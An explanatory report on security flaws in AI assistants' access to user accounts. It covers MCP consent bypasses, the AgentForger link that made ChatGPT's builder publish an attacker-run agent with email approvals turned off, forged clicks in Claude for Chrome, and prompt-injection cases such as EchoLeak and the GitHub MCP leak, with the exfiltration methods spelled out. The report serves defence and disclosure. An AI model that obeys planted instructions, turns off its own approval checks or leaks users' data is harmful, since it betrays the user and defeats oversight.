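Obsidian found these mistakes in servers that companies were already offering to customers. The most serious case was at an unnamed organisation. Its MCP server had no consent page, and its authorisation server treated the MCP server as a trusted client and had consent switched off. The MCP server also put the address where the final code would be sent inside the state value, where an attacker could replace it with his own. He did not need to register a program. If a signed-in user clicked his link, he received a code for her account. The resulting token contained her username and an access key, so he could also bypass the MCP server and use the underlying service directly.

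Square, a payments company, had done more. Its MCP server, which gave assistants access to merchants' records and transactions, showed users a consent page before sending them to Square's authorisation server. But it did not tie that consent to the user's browser, so an attacker could approve his own program and then send a merchant the link to the authorisation server. In Obsidian's demonstration, the merchant's account had already authorised Square's MCP server. After one click on the researchers' link, they had a token that let them call Square's services for that merchant. The exposed data included transaction history and bank account details.

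Someone else had already reported the same flaw to Square, which marked Obsidian's report as a duplicate. Square's first fix restricted the redirect URIs that clients could register. This can work well, because an attacker cannot use a code sent to an approved address unless they can read it there. However, Square applied the restriction only to new registrations, so the attack still worked through clients that an attacker had registered before the fix.

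Obsidian reported its findings to the affected companies in July and August 2025, and they fixed the flaws in late September. Obsidian does not report that criminals used any of the flaws. The findings are still strong evidence that the design is hard to get right, because one server was vulnerable even though it had a consent page. On 25 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers added explicit advice on these attacks to their security guidance.

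Client ID Metadata Documents, the newer method of identifying an assistant by a web address, could remove the need for many proxies. If the accounting service's own authorisation server can recognise Ruth's assistant without a shared client ID, her approval applies to that assistant alone. Obsidian expects more services to build MCP in directly for this reason, but only 3 of the 78 MCP authorisation servers it tested supported the documents. Adoption may have grown since. An attacker can also publish a metadata document for his own program, so a proxy that keeps its shared client ID would still need to get consent for each client and check which browser gave it.

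### AgentForger: one link, a new agent

In the attacks on proxies, the attacker obtains a token and makes the calls himself. With AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT, the attacker did not need a token, because the victim's click created an agent inside her account that worked for the attacker. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) disclosed the flaw on 23 July. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, had reported it to OpenAI the month before.

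Workspace Agents is a ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents that use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. An agent can run on a schedule without anyone opening ChatGPT. To make one, an employee describes what she wants in a chat with a program called the builder. She then reviews the result, connects the services, decides which actions need her approval, tests the agent and publishes it. According to an OpenAI security overview, actions that write or change data require human approval by default, but the agent's author can alter this.

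Zenity Labs, the company's research group, found that a link to the builder could contain the opening instructions for a new agent. The builder submitted these instructions as soon as the page loaded, as if the user had typed them, without letting her review them first. An attacker could write a complete set of instructions, put them in a link to ChatGPT's genuine website and email the link to an employee. Zenity's sample email offered a time-saving agent template.

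The attack worked only if three conditions held. The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT, she needed access to Workspace Agents, and she must already have authorised at least one connector. Zenity's instructions told the builder to use existing connectors and not to start any new connection, so no consent screen appeared. After the click, the builder did the rest:

1. It created an agent from a ready-made template and attached the victim's connectors.
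2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask", so the agent could send mail without her permission.
3. It published the agent and set up a recurring schedule.
4. It started a test run in Preview Mode, which used her real accounts and the new approval settings.

At each run the agent looked in the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed the results to the attacker, who could therefore give it new tasks without another click. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the agent ran every hour, but Zenity Labs describes several hourly schedules, staggered so that it ran every five minutes. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports twelve schedules.

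In Zenity's tests, according to The Decoder, the agent compiled a list of the organisation's staff and projects and found a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs. After being told it was taking part in a data-protection exercise, it searched Slack for passwords and sent the attacker a database username and password it found there. It also used the victim's real Teams account to ask colleagues to sign in on a page the attacker controlled, a request they might have distrusted from a stranger.

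OpenAI accepted Zenity's report on 5 June 2026, a day after receiving it, and fixed the flaw on 8 June. According to The Decoder, the fix removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported that no abuse had been detected.

Zenity traced the attack to two design decisions. The builder acted on text from a link without confirmation, and the same text could switch off the approvals that should have limited the damage. Removing the link feature stops the automatic submission. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder says whether OpenAI also stopped instructions to the builder from changing approval settings. If not, an attacker who finds another way to send the builder a message could again turn off approvals. A safer design would require users to change those settings themselves, on a page the builder cannot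 operate.

AgentForger also differs from indirect prompt injection, in which the commands are in an email or document that the model reads. A model may learn to treat such commands as suspect, but AgentForger's instructions arrived as the user's own message, so the builder had much less reason to treat them that way.

### Claude for Chrome: a click the user never made

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude open pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. Many people have several extensions from different developers, and some of these can read and change the pages the user visits.

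In late April 2026 the browser security company LayerX showed that other extensions could send commands to Claude for Chrome, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from the claude.ai website without checking which program on the page had sent them, so a rogue extension could insert a script into the page and make Claude carry out any prompt, including actions in Gmail, Google Drive and the code-hosting site GitHub. In May Anthropic stopped the page from sending its own prompts and limited it to requesting nine fixed tasks built into Claude's extension.

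Researchers at Manifold Security then found that a rogue extension could still start those tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had restricted which requests could be made, but not who could make them. Three of the nine tasks involve the user's Gmail, latest Google document with its comments, and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts a task when it detects a click on a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a person or a script made each click, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark, so a script could create the button, click it and start the task.

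By default, Claude asks for approval before it acts, so Ruth would see a request to read her mail and could refuse it. If she had turned on "Act without asking", the task would run immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 on a standard ten-point severity scale with approvals on, and 9.6 with them off. The Hacker News (2026) examined version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed that it did not check for forged clicks.

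These ratings may overstate how serious the flaw is. The attacker needs an extension on Ruth's computer that can already run scripts on claude.ai, and since May he has not been able to choose the wording of the task. The Hacker News explains how a rogue extension would start a task, but not how it would collect what Claude found. Still, an extension with access to one website should not be able to start a search of her mailbox.

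Manifold also reported a less immediate problem. Claude's side panel could start with all approval checks off if the panel's address contained a certain setting, and a warning banner appeared only after the session had begun. Only Claude for Chrome could build such an address, so an outside attacker would first need to exploit another flaw. The attacker could then combine the setting with a forged click to avoid the approval request, even if Ruth had left approvals on.

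Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said the forged click belonged to the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which it described as "open pending a complete fix". It argued that the extension used the panel setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. By 9 June Anthropic had marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved, but on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80. The Hacker News found no public response from Anthropic to Manifold's findings as of 14 July. Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* said it was not known whether a new version released on 16 July fixed the flaw.

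Anthropic has since announced the end of the beta period in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* and described a replacement for the side panel in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Manifold's July tests do not cover the new panel, so they do not show whether the current version accepts forged clicks. The general-availability announcement also reports tests of prompt injection, but success in those tests would not rule out this flaw, because they measure whether hostile text can mislead the model. The flaw was in the extension's code, and Manifold could forge the click whichever Claude model the user had selected.

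### A valid session does not show who formed the request

The accounting service recognised Ruth's browser, ChatGPT recognised her account, and Claude for Chrome recognised a page on claude.ai. All of these checks can succeed when someone else wrote the request. Weizman likewise argues in *ThisBash Escape*, based on research on Claude's connected products, that a signed-in web session is not by itself evidence that the user authorised a command.

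The fixes require evidence that an outside attacker cannot easily supply. A state value tied to a cookie shows that the browser finishing a request also began it. The browser's mark on a genuine click shows that no script generated it. If the ChatGPT builder had left the text from the link in the message box, the user would have had to press send and could have read the instructions first. She might still have sent them, particularly if the email had told her to expect a long template.

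These measures don't help once an attacker controls the channel through which the user gives orders. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes a test in which researchers at the identity company Okta assumed that an attacker had already taken over a user's chat account. From that account, they got OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders by chat, to reveal a credential. Sensitive actions therefore need confirmation through another channel, such as a prompt on the user's computer that cannot be answered through chat.

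In the meantime, users can reduce their exposure by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions they do not fully trust, as Malwarebytes advises. Ruth can also disconnect services that her assistant no longer needs. A forged request in ChatGPT or at an MCP proxy can use only the access she has already approved, so disconnecting them reduces what an attacker could reach.

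## How do users' own mistakes give an agent too much access?

An assistant can end up with more access than it needs even if nobody deceives its user. A user may approve every permission an honest application requests, connect it to a work account without telling their employer, or forget to disconnect it when they stop using it. They may also approve an agent's actions without reading them. These mistakes often do no harm at the time, but they let an attacker do more if he later steals the application's access token or misleads the model. The web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach on 19 April 2026 that began with access of this kind.

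### The Vercel breach

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer. The product was genuine, and neither company suggests that anyone tricked the employee.

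In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's servers on Amazon's cloud. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer, and shut down both the servers and the consumer product. It realised only in April, when Vercel supplied more information, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to its users. Someone had apparently used one of them to enter Vercel's account on Google Workspace, a service for company mail, documents and calendars.

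According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's account on Vercel's platform, and moved from there into an internal environment. He then read some of the environment variables that customers store with Vercel, but only ones the customers had not marked "sensitive". These variables are website settings that often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials, later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October.

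Early accounts of the breach conflict. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) at first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On 21 April the company corrected the date to February 2026, which shortened the period to about two months, and withdrew its claim that customers' secrets were exposed across the platform. The February date comes from Hudson Rock, a security firm that found password-stealing malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer that month. Trend Micro treats the infection as the confirmed start of the attack, whereas The Hacker News (2026) reports it only as a possible cause. Context.ai does not mention it in its statement of 19 April.

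The stolen token's permissions are also unclear. OX Security, another security firm, says the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in through it. The extension requested permission to read Google Drive files, which sounds much narrower than "Allow All". Neither company's bulletin lists the token's scopes or explains how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the whole account.

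### The employee, the vendor and Vercel's settings

The employee used a work account for a product that Vercel had not adopted, and accepted every permission. A token for a personal account would not have given access to Vercel's Workspace, and one with fewer permissions would have given access to less of it. Still, access to mail alone can be enough to reach other services, because many send password resets by email.

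However, the employee did not cause the theft, because Context.ai held the token and the intruder could take it no matter how carefully the employee had read the consent screen. A company that connects assistants to other services holds tokens for many users, so one break-in can expose accounts at many organisations. Vercel warned that the wider compromise of Context.ai's application might affect hundreds of users. In SecurityBrief UK, the chief executive of Polygraf AI compared the incident with the 2025 Salesloft-Drift breach, in which attackers stole tokens from one integration provider and entered hundreds of its customers' systems.

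Vercel's own settings contributed too. According to Context.ai, Vercel's Google Workspace configuration appears to have let an employee grant these broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but Vercel's bulletin does not address this point. Vercel's platform also left customers' variables readable unless someone marked each one as sensitive, which Trend Micro considers the most consequential part of the breach. According to The Hacker News, Vercel said the day after the disclosure that it was making "sensitive" the default for new variables.

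Better advice about consent screens would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem. The employee could not have made the connection alone if Vercel had required an administrator's approval for outside applications, and the attacker would have found much less to read if customers' variables had been marked sensitive by default.

### Why applications ask for too much

Users often grant too much access because the application requests too much. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client should request every scope on a server's published list if the server doesn't specify which ones are necessary when it first refuses access.

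According to the protocol's own security guidance, an attacker who steals one token with broad permissions over files, databases and administration can use all of them without triggering another approval. The owner may also hesitate to revoke such a token, because everything that depends on it will stop working. The guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake, yet the fallback has the client request every scope the server has published.

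The Model Context Protocol maintainers defend the fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client knows too little about a particular service to choose among its scopes. If it requests them all, the authorisation server and the user can decide which to allow. That is a fair point about the client, but Ruth may not know what an accounting system's scopes mean either. She can grant fewer only if the consent screen lets her select them individually or the authorisation server narrows the request. Otherwise she has to accept or refuse the whole list, and she will probably accept it because the assistant won't work without it. Server operators can avoid the problem by specifying the necessary scopes in the server's first refusal and keeping the published list short.

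All-or-nothing permission screens have been slow to disappear. In 2018, Google proposed letting users approve permissions separately. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, found that services such as Dropbox and Zoom still did not offer this choice. Those services may have changed since.

### What people understand when they consent

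People seem to understand consent screens fairly well when asked to think about them. *OAuthHub* (2026) proposes a local program that passes an application only the data it needs. In its user study, participants considered requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking application Notability. Between 91% and 97% understood that the conventional permissions would give the application full access to the relevant personal data. More than 40% leaned towards refusing each application's request, and participants were more willing to accept the narrower requests.

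This suggests that many people grant broad access because nobody offers them anything narrower. But the participants were answering questions about permissions, whereas Ruth is usually trying to get a tool working so she can get back to work. Participants may also have said they would refuse permissions that they would grant in practice.

People can understand a permission and still misjudge its risk. Balash and colleagues asked 214 Google users about the applications connected to their own accounts. Participants worried most about applications seeing personal information such as an email address, and less about applications that could read or change their mail, calendars or stored files. The researchers suggest that people extended their trust in Google to the applications, since some participants believed Google had vetted those applications.

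Neither study was about AI agents, for which the same permission can have less predictable consequences. A conventional program sends mail under conditions written into its code, but an assistant may send a message because of something it has just read. Ruth cannot tell from the words "send email on your behalf" which kind of program she is approving.

### Forgotten connections and unapproved tools

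An application with a refresh token can keep its access long after the user has stopped thinking about it. In the study by Balash and colleagues, 79% of participants said they rarely or never reviewed the applications connected to their accounts. After looking at the list, 95% wanted a reminder to review it at least once a year.

If an attacker has copied a token, it can keep working after the vendor abandons its product and shuts down its servers, until the token expires or someone revokes it. Users may reasonably assume that the connection ended with the product, but they have to remove the application from their account as well as stop using it.

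On work accounts, the employer may not know that the connection exists. Polygraf AI's chief executive summed up the Vercel breach as "One employee. One AI app. 'Allow All.'" Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins, argues that the permissions employees grant are invisible to IT administrators and create permanent access. Both companies sell security products and benefit from the alarm, but administrators cannot review a connection they don't know about, or remove it when the employee changes jobs or the vendor reports a breach.

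### Approving an agent's actions

Some agents ask for permission again before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reported that the figure had risen to 97%.

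A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped paying attention. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users examine some of what the agent shows them, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security, such as when Claude has misunderstood the task.

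Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a specially prepared environment, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

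The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they cannot easily explain why testers did worse as the prompts accumulated. That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request the more requests they see.

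Developers also admit to approving agents' actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is dangerous because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. The survey cannot explain why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make people more careful. The sample was not representative, and developers reported their behavior from memory.

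Users who approve actions without close review are not always careless. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have been watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command. This works only if they notice a harmful action in time to stop it, and some actions, such as sending an email, take effect immediately.

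### From repeated prompts to standing permission

Users who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Some rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A user who sets such a rule to avoid interruptions during one task may leave it in place for the next, when the agent may read material from strangers.

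*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it does not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

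Fatigue is only part of the problem, because many prompts show the command the agent would run but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A user could therefore read every prompt carefully and still have no good way to decide whether to approve it.

Refusing an agent's requests may not be enough to limit what it does. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent try a different approach and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. An agent can also do more than the user intended while staying within its permissions. If Ruth lets her assistant edit a shared calendar to move one meeting, the permission also covers every other meeting on it.

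### Asking for less, and asking less often

Step-up authorisation, in which an assistant requests new scopes only when it needs them, reduces what a stolen token can do. It also lets Ruth judge each request in light of what she has just asked for. But it adds consent screens, and too many could cause the same fatigue as prompts for single actions.

For this reason, the Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that servers request related scopes together if people commonly use them together. It also allows servers to include scopes that a client may need soon. This interrupts Ruth less often but may grant access that she never uses. Implementation mistakes can also make the method unusable. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an endless loop of requests that occurred when a client did not retain its earlier scopes. The July 2026 revision prevents this by having clients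 carry their earlier scopes forward.

Agents could also ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether the user can undo the action, and that irreversible actions require a stronger warning or a second confirmation. Ruth would not have to approve every search of her mail, but the assistant would ask before sending a contract outside the company. If it rarely asked, she would have more reason to read each request.

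*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a related method in which people without a software background write reusable, plain-language rules about spending, sending, deleting and seeing private information. A rule can settle a later request or return it to the user. This suits Ruth better than a list of technical commands, but a rule she wrote for one situation may not suit another. For example, permission to email clients might be sensible when she is arranging meetings but unwise when the assistant is handling a legal dispute.

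Old access also needs a limit. Balash and colleagues suggest revoking access automatically after a period of disuse, or requiring users to approve it again each year. Automatic revocation is attractive because users don't have to remember to review a list. With an AI agent, however, the provider would have to distinguish Ruth's use from the agent's own activity, because an agent that checks her mailbox every night looks active even if she has not opened the application for months.

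Annual approval might not have prevented the Vercel breach. Context.ai released AI Office Suite in June 2025 and detected the intruder the following March, so the employee's grant was probably less than a year old. Expiry limits the build-up of forgotten access, but attackers can still steal a recent grant. Trend Micro recommends that organisations also treat each connected application as an outside supplier, by reviewing it before use, renewing its approval periodically and monitoring what it does.

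### Cross App Access

Organisations can also take the decision away from individual employees. Cross App Access is a protocol, built as an extension of OAuth, that lets an organisation manage connections between applications through its identity provider, the service employees use to sign in. The Model Context Protocol has adopted it under the name Enterprise-Managed Authorization. A connection works like this:

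1. An administrator allows a connector, such as one for the company's project tracker, for certain groups of employees.
2. Ruth signs in to her assistant through the identity provider. If company policy allows her the connector, the assistant receives a signed statement of her identity.
3. The assistant presents this statement to the authorisation server for the project tracker, which checks it and issues an access token.

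Ruth does not see a separate consent screen for the project tracker. According to Atlassian, whose workplace software supports the extension, the service can still issue its own tokens with limited scopes. The administrator has a record of the connections and can end Ruth's access when she leaves. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* adds that administrators can shorten the lifetime of access tokens without inconveniencing staff, because the assistant can check with the identity provider again without asking them. A stolen token would then be useful for less time.

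Administrators can also require that a connector use only the company's identity provider, so employees cannot accidentally link a personal account to a work tool. The Vercel employee did the reverse, linking a work account to a consumer tool. Cross App Access alone would not have prevented this, because it manages approved connections but does not block others. Vercel would also have needed a Google Workspace rule blocking unapproved applications.

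The method works only if the assistant, the service and the identity provider all support it. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider, and supported services included Asana, Canva and Figma. WorkOS, which sells sign-in tools to software companies, reports that Claude later added connectors for Datadog, Notion and Slack. Employees who need an unsupported service may still have to use ordinary consent screens.

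Central management can also spread an administrator's mistake to many users. One customer quoted by Anthropic set up connections for 2,000 employees, who found them ready when they first logged in. If an administrator enables an unnecessary connector for that many people, every employee's assistant gets access that many of them would never have requested. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say the extension limits access according to each employee's existing groups and roles, but those roles reflect what the employee needs for her whole job. Ruth may need to read every client's file over a year, but her assistant needs only one to prepare for Thursday's meeting.

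## How can text that an assistant reads take control of its tools?

An assistant with access to all of Ruth's mail and files is useful to anyone who can give it orders. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants orders in something the assistant will read while working for her. Anyone who knows her email address can do this by sending her a message.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. Before each step, the AI application combines the developer's instructions, Ruth's request, the conversation so far and any tool results into a single sequence of tokens. The model then predicts what should come next, which may be a sentence for Ruth or a call to a tool.

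Developers try to keep the parts separate. They put markers in the sequence to show where Ruth's words and a tool's output begin, and they train models to treat her words as instructions and the output as information. But the markers are only more tokens, and training only makes some responses more likely than others. An operating system can refuse to run a file that lacks permission, but a model has no comparable way to stop a sentence in an email from influencing what it does next.

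In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separate channel, because a model has to interpret an email to summarise it. Developers also cannot have the model ignore every instruction in an email, because Ruth may want it to follow some of them, for example when she asks it to work through a list of tasks from a colleague.

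Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, a stranger can influence it without access to the conversation. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, who wanted a chatbot to break its own rules. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. In Microsoft's Edge browser, for instance, text invisible to the user on an open web page could influence the assistant in the sidebar.

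Researchers have compared letting an assistant read untrusted text to running a stranger's program. An attacker can place instructions on a page that a search will find, in code that programmers import, in an image or in an email. The attacker can also get a user to copy text from a website and paste it into a chat. The first instruction may be very short, because it can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

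### An inbox summary that sends a file

Suppose Ruth's assistant can use her company's mail server and document store, and she has allowed it to send mail without asking her each time. She asks it to summarize the day's messages. One is from a stranger and seems to be about a delivery. Further down, in white text on a white background, the stranger has written instructions to find the company's current price list, send it to an outside address and leave this message out of the summary. The model follows these instructions.

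| What happens | What the server checks | What its log records |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant requests the day's messages, including the stranger's. | The mail server finds a valid token for Ruth's account, meant for this server and with permission to read mail. | Ruth's account, through the assistant, read 14 messages. |
| The assistant searches for the price list and opens it. | The document store finds a second valid token, with permission to read files. | Ruth's account, through the assistant, opened the price list. |
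| The assistant emails the price list to the outside address. | The mail server finds that the first token is still valid and also permits sending. | Ruth's account, through the assistant, sent a message with one attachment. |
| The assistant gives Ruth a summary of 13 messages. | No server checks anything. | Neither server records anything. |

The stranger has made the assistant a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority. Every entry in these logs is accurate, and the entries would look much the same if Ruth had asked the assistant to send the price list to a customer.

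Neither server received Ruth's request, so neither could detect that summarising her mail does not require a price list. The AI application had both her request and the stranger's message. Its record of the session is therefore the best evidence for an investigator, if the company running the assistant keeps it and Ruth's employer can get it. The mail server's log can still help somewhat, because a security team might notice an attachment going to an address that nobody at the company has written to before.

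A token that allowed only reading mail would have prevented the file from being sent by email. But an assistant can also send data to an attacker by opening a web page or displaying an image, and users rarely think of these actions as sending data.

### Whose command the assistant followed

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe precisely what goes wrong in a case like Ruth's. They write an agent's next action as a sample from a probability distribution:

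*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Trₜ₋₁*, *Mₜ* )

Here *f* is the language model, *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* is the record of earlier actions and what they returned, and *M* is the agent's memory. Ruth's request is *p*, and the stranger's email is in *Tr*. The model chooses an action based on everything to the right of the bar, and nothing in the formula limits it to following instructions in *p*.

The framework then sets four conditions for a secure action:

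- Task alignment requires the agent's overall course of action to serve an objective that the user authorised.
- Action alignment requires each individual action to serve that objective.
- Source authorisation requires the instructions behind an action to come from an authenticated source, such as the signed-in user.
- Data isolation requires information to flow only to places where its source has permission to send it.

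Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a failure of both source authorisation and action alignment. Source authorisation fails when an instruction that led to the action came from an unauthenticated source, and action alignment fails when the action does not serve the user's objective. When Ruth's assistant emails the price list, it is following the stranger's command, and sending the file does not help summarise her mail. The assistant had already failed both conditions when it opened the price list, before any data left the company.

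The definition includes action alignment because people often want an assistant to follow a stranger's instructions. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but she wants the assistant to follow it. A filter that removed every instruction from outside material would make the assistant useless for this task.

However, the framework has trouble with an attack that changes one detail of something the user asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation of source authorisation. But their combined formula accepts an unauthenticated instruction whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective, as this purchase does, so it would allow the payment. The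 same problem would arise if Ruth asked her assistant to pay a supplier's invoice and a forged email supplied a new account number, since she wanted the invoice paid and only the recipient would be wrong.

The framework also describes an ideal that no current system meets. A defence that applied it would need to know which of the many passages the model has read caused a given action, and Siu and colleagues regard that as an open research problem. Every attack in the 87 papers they reviewed violated at least one of the four conditions, but they do not claim that the list is complete.

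### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Users cannot inspect what caused a model's action, but they can look at what its tools allow. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test of this kind. He warns that an attacker can steal data from an assistant that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
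- a way to communicate with the outside world

Ruth's assistant meets all three conditions because it can read the company's files, it reads mail from strangers, and it can send messages. A user can create this combination without noticing, because the tools may come from different companies and each may seem harmless alone. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to combine tools in this way. The third condition is especially easy to overlook, since any tool that requests a web address can send out private data by putting it in the address. The assistant can also put the data in a link, which sends it when the user clicks.

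Removing any one of the three prevents theft. Willison lists cases in widely used products from April 2023 onwards, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. He says that almost all the vendors fixed them promptly, usually by removing the third, the route that carried the data out. A vendor cannot close that route for a user who assembles her own set of tools.

An attacker can also do harm without stealing data. Suppose Ruth's assistant can read her mail and edit her files but cannot send messages, open web pages or display images. A stranger's email could still lead it to delete a folder or change a supplier's bank details. The attacker would receive no data and might not learn whether the attack had worked, but he would get the company's money if it then paid his account. Siu and colleagues count deleted data and redirected funds among an attacker's aims.

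This kind of damage requires only that an assistant reads untrusted content and can change something. Greshake and colleagues warned that injected text could also mislead the user, by making a model summarise a document wrongly or hide certain sources, which requires no power to act. Willison presents the trifecta as a warning about stolen data, and it works well as one. But removing an assistant's means of sending data out does not by itself make it safe to leave alone with a user's files.

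### EchoLeak: an exit through Microsoft's own domain

A data-theft technique reported in 2025 targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) describes how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

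The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company, which the victim did not have to open. When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches the user's data for relevant passages and adds them to what the model reads, so the email had to turn up in that search. To make a match more likely, the researchers wrote one long message that repeated the instructions under headings about several common workplace subjects. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed these because the researchers worded them as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant.

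The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context, which could include the chat history and any mail or documents Copilot had retrieved. Copilot could not email the information to the attacker, so the researchers had it display an image in its answer. A browser loads an image by requesting its web address, and this image's address contained the stolen data.

Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative format. The browser also loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from any address it received. The victim's browser sent the request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server.

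According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies published on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. According to Ravia, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft to fix the flaw.

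Willison's list includes earlier cases, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete leak from a production system. Ravia more carefully calls it the first "zero-click" attack of its kind on a major AI product, meaning that it did not depend on any particular action by the victim. The victim still had to ask Copilot something that brought up the attacker's email, but Copilot users routinely ask it questions.

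### GitHub: from a public issue to private code

EchoLeak depended on several mistakes that Microsoft could correct. That same spring, Invariant Labs, an AI security company, published a case that is harder to fix because every component worked as its developers intended.

A programmer on GitHub can make some repositories (projects) public and keep others private. Anyone with an account can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers put instructions in such an issue. The user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server and asked the assistant to look at the open issues in his public repository. The assistant read the planted issue, opened his private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The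 pull request was in the public repository, so anyone could read the names of his private projects, his salary and his plan to move to South America.

The GitHub MCP server alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta, since it could read text from strangers, open private code and publish what it found. It could reach private repositories because it uses the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

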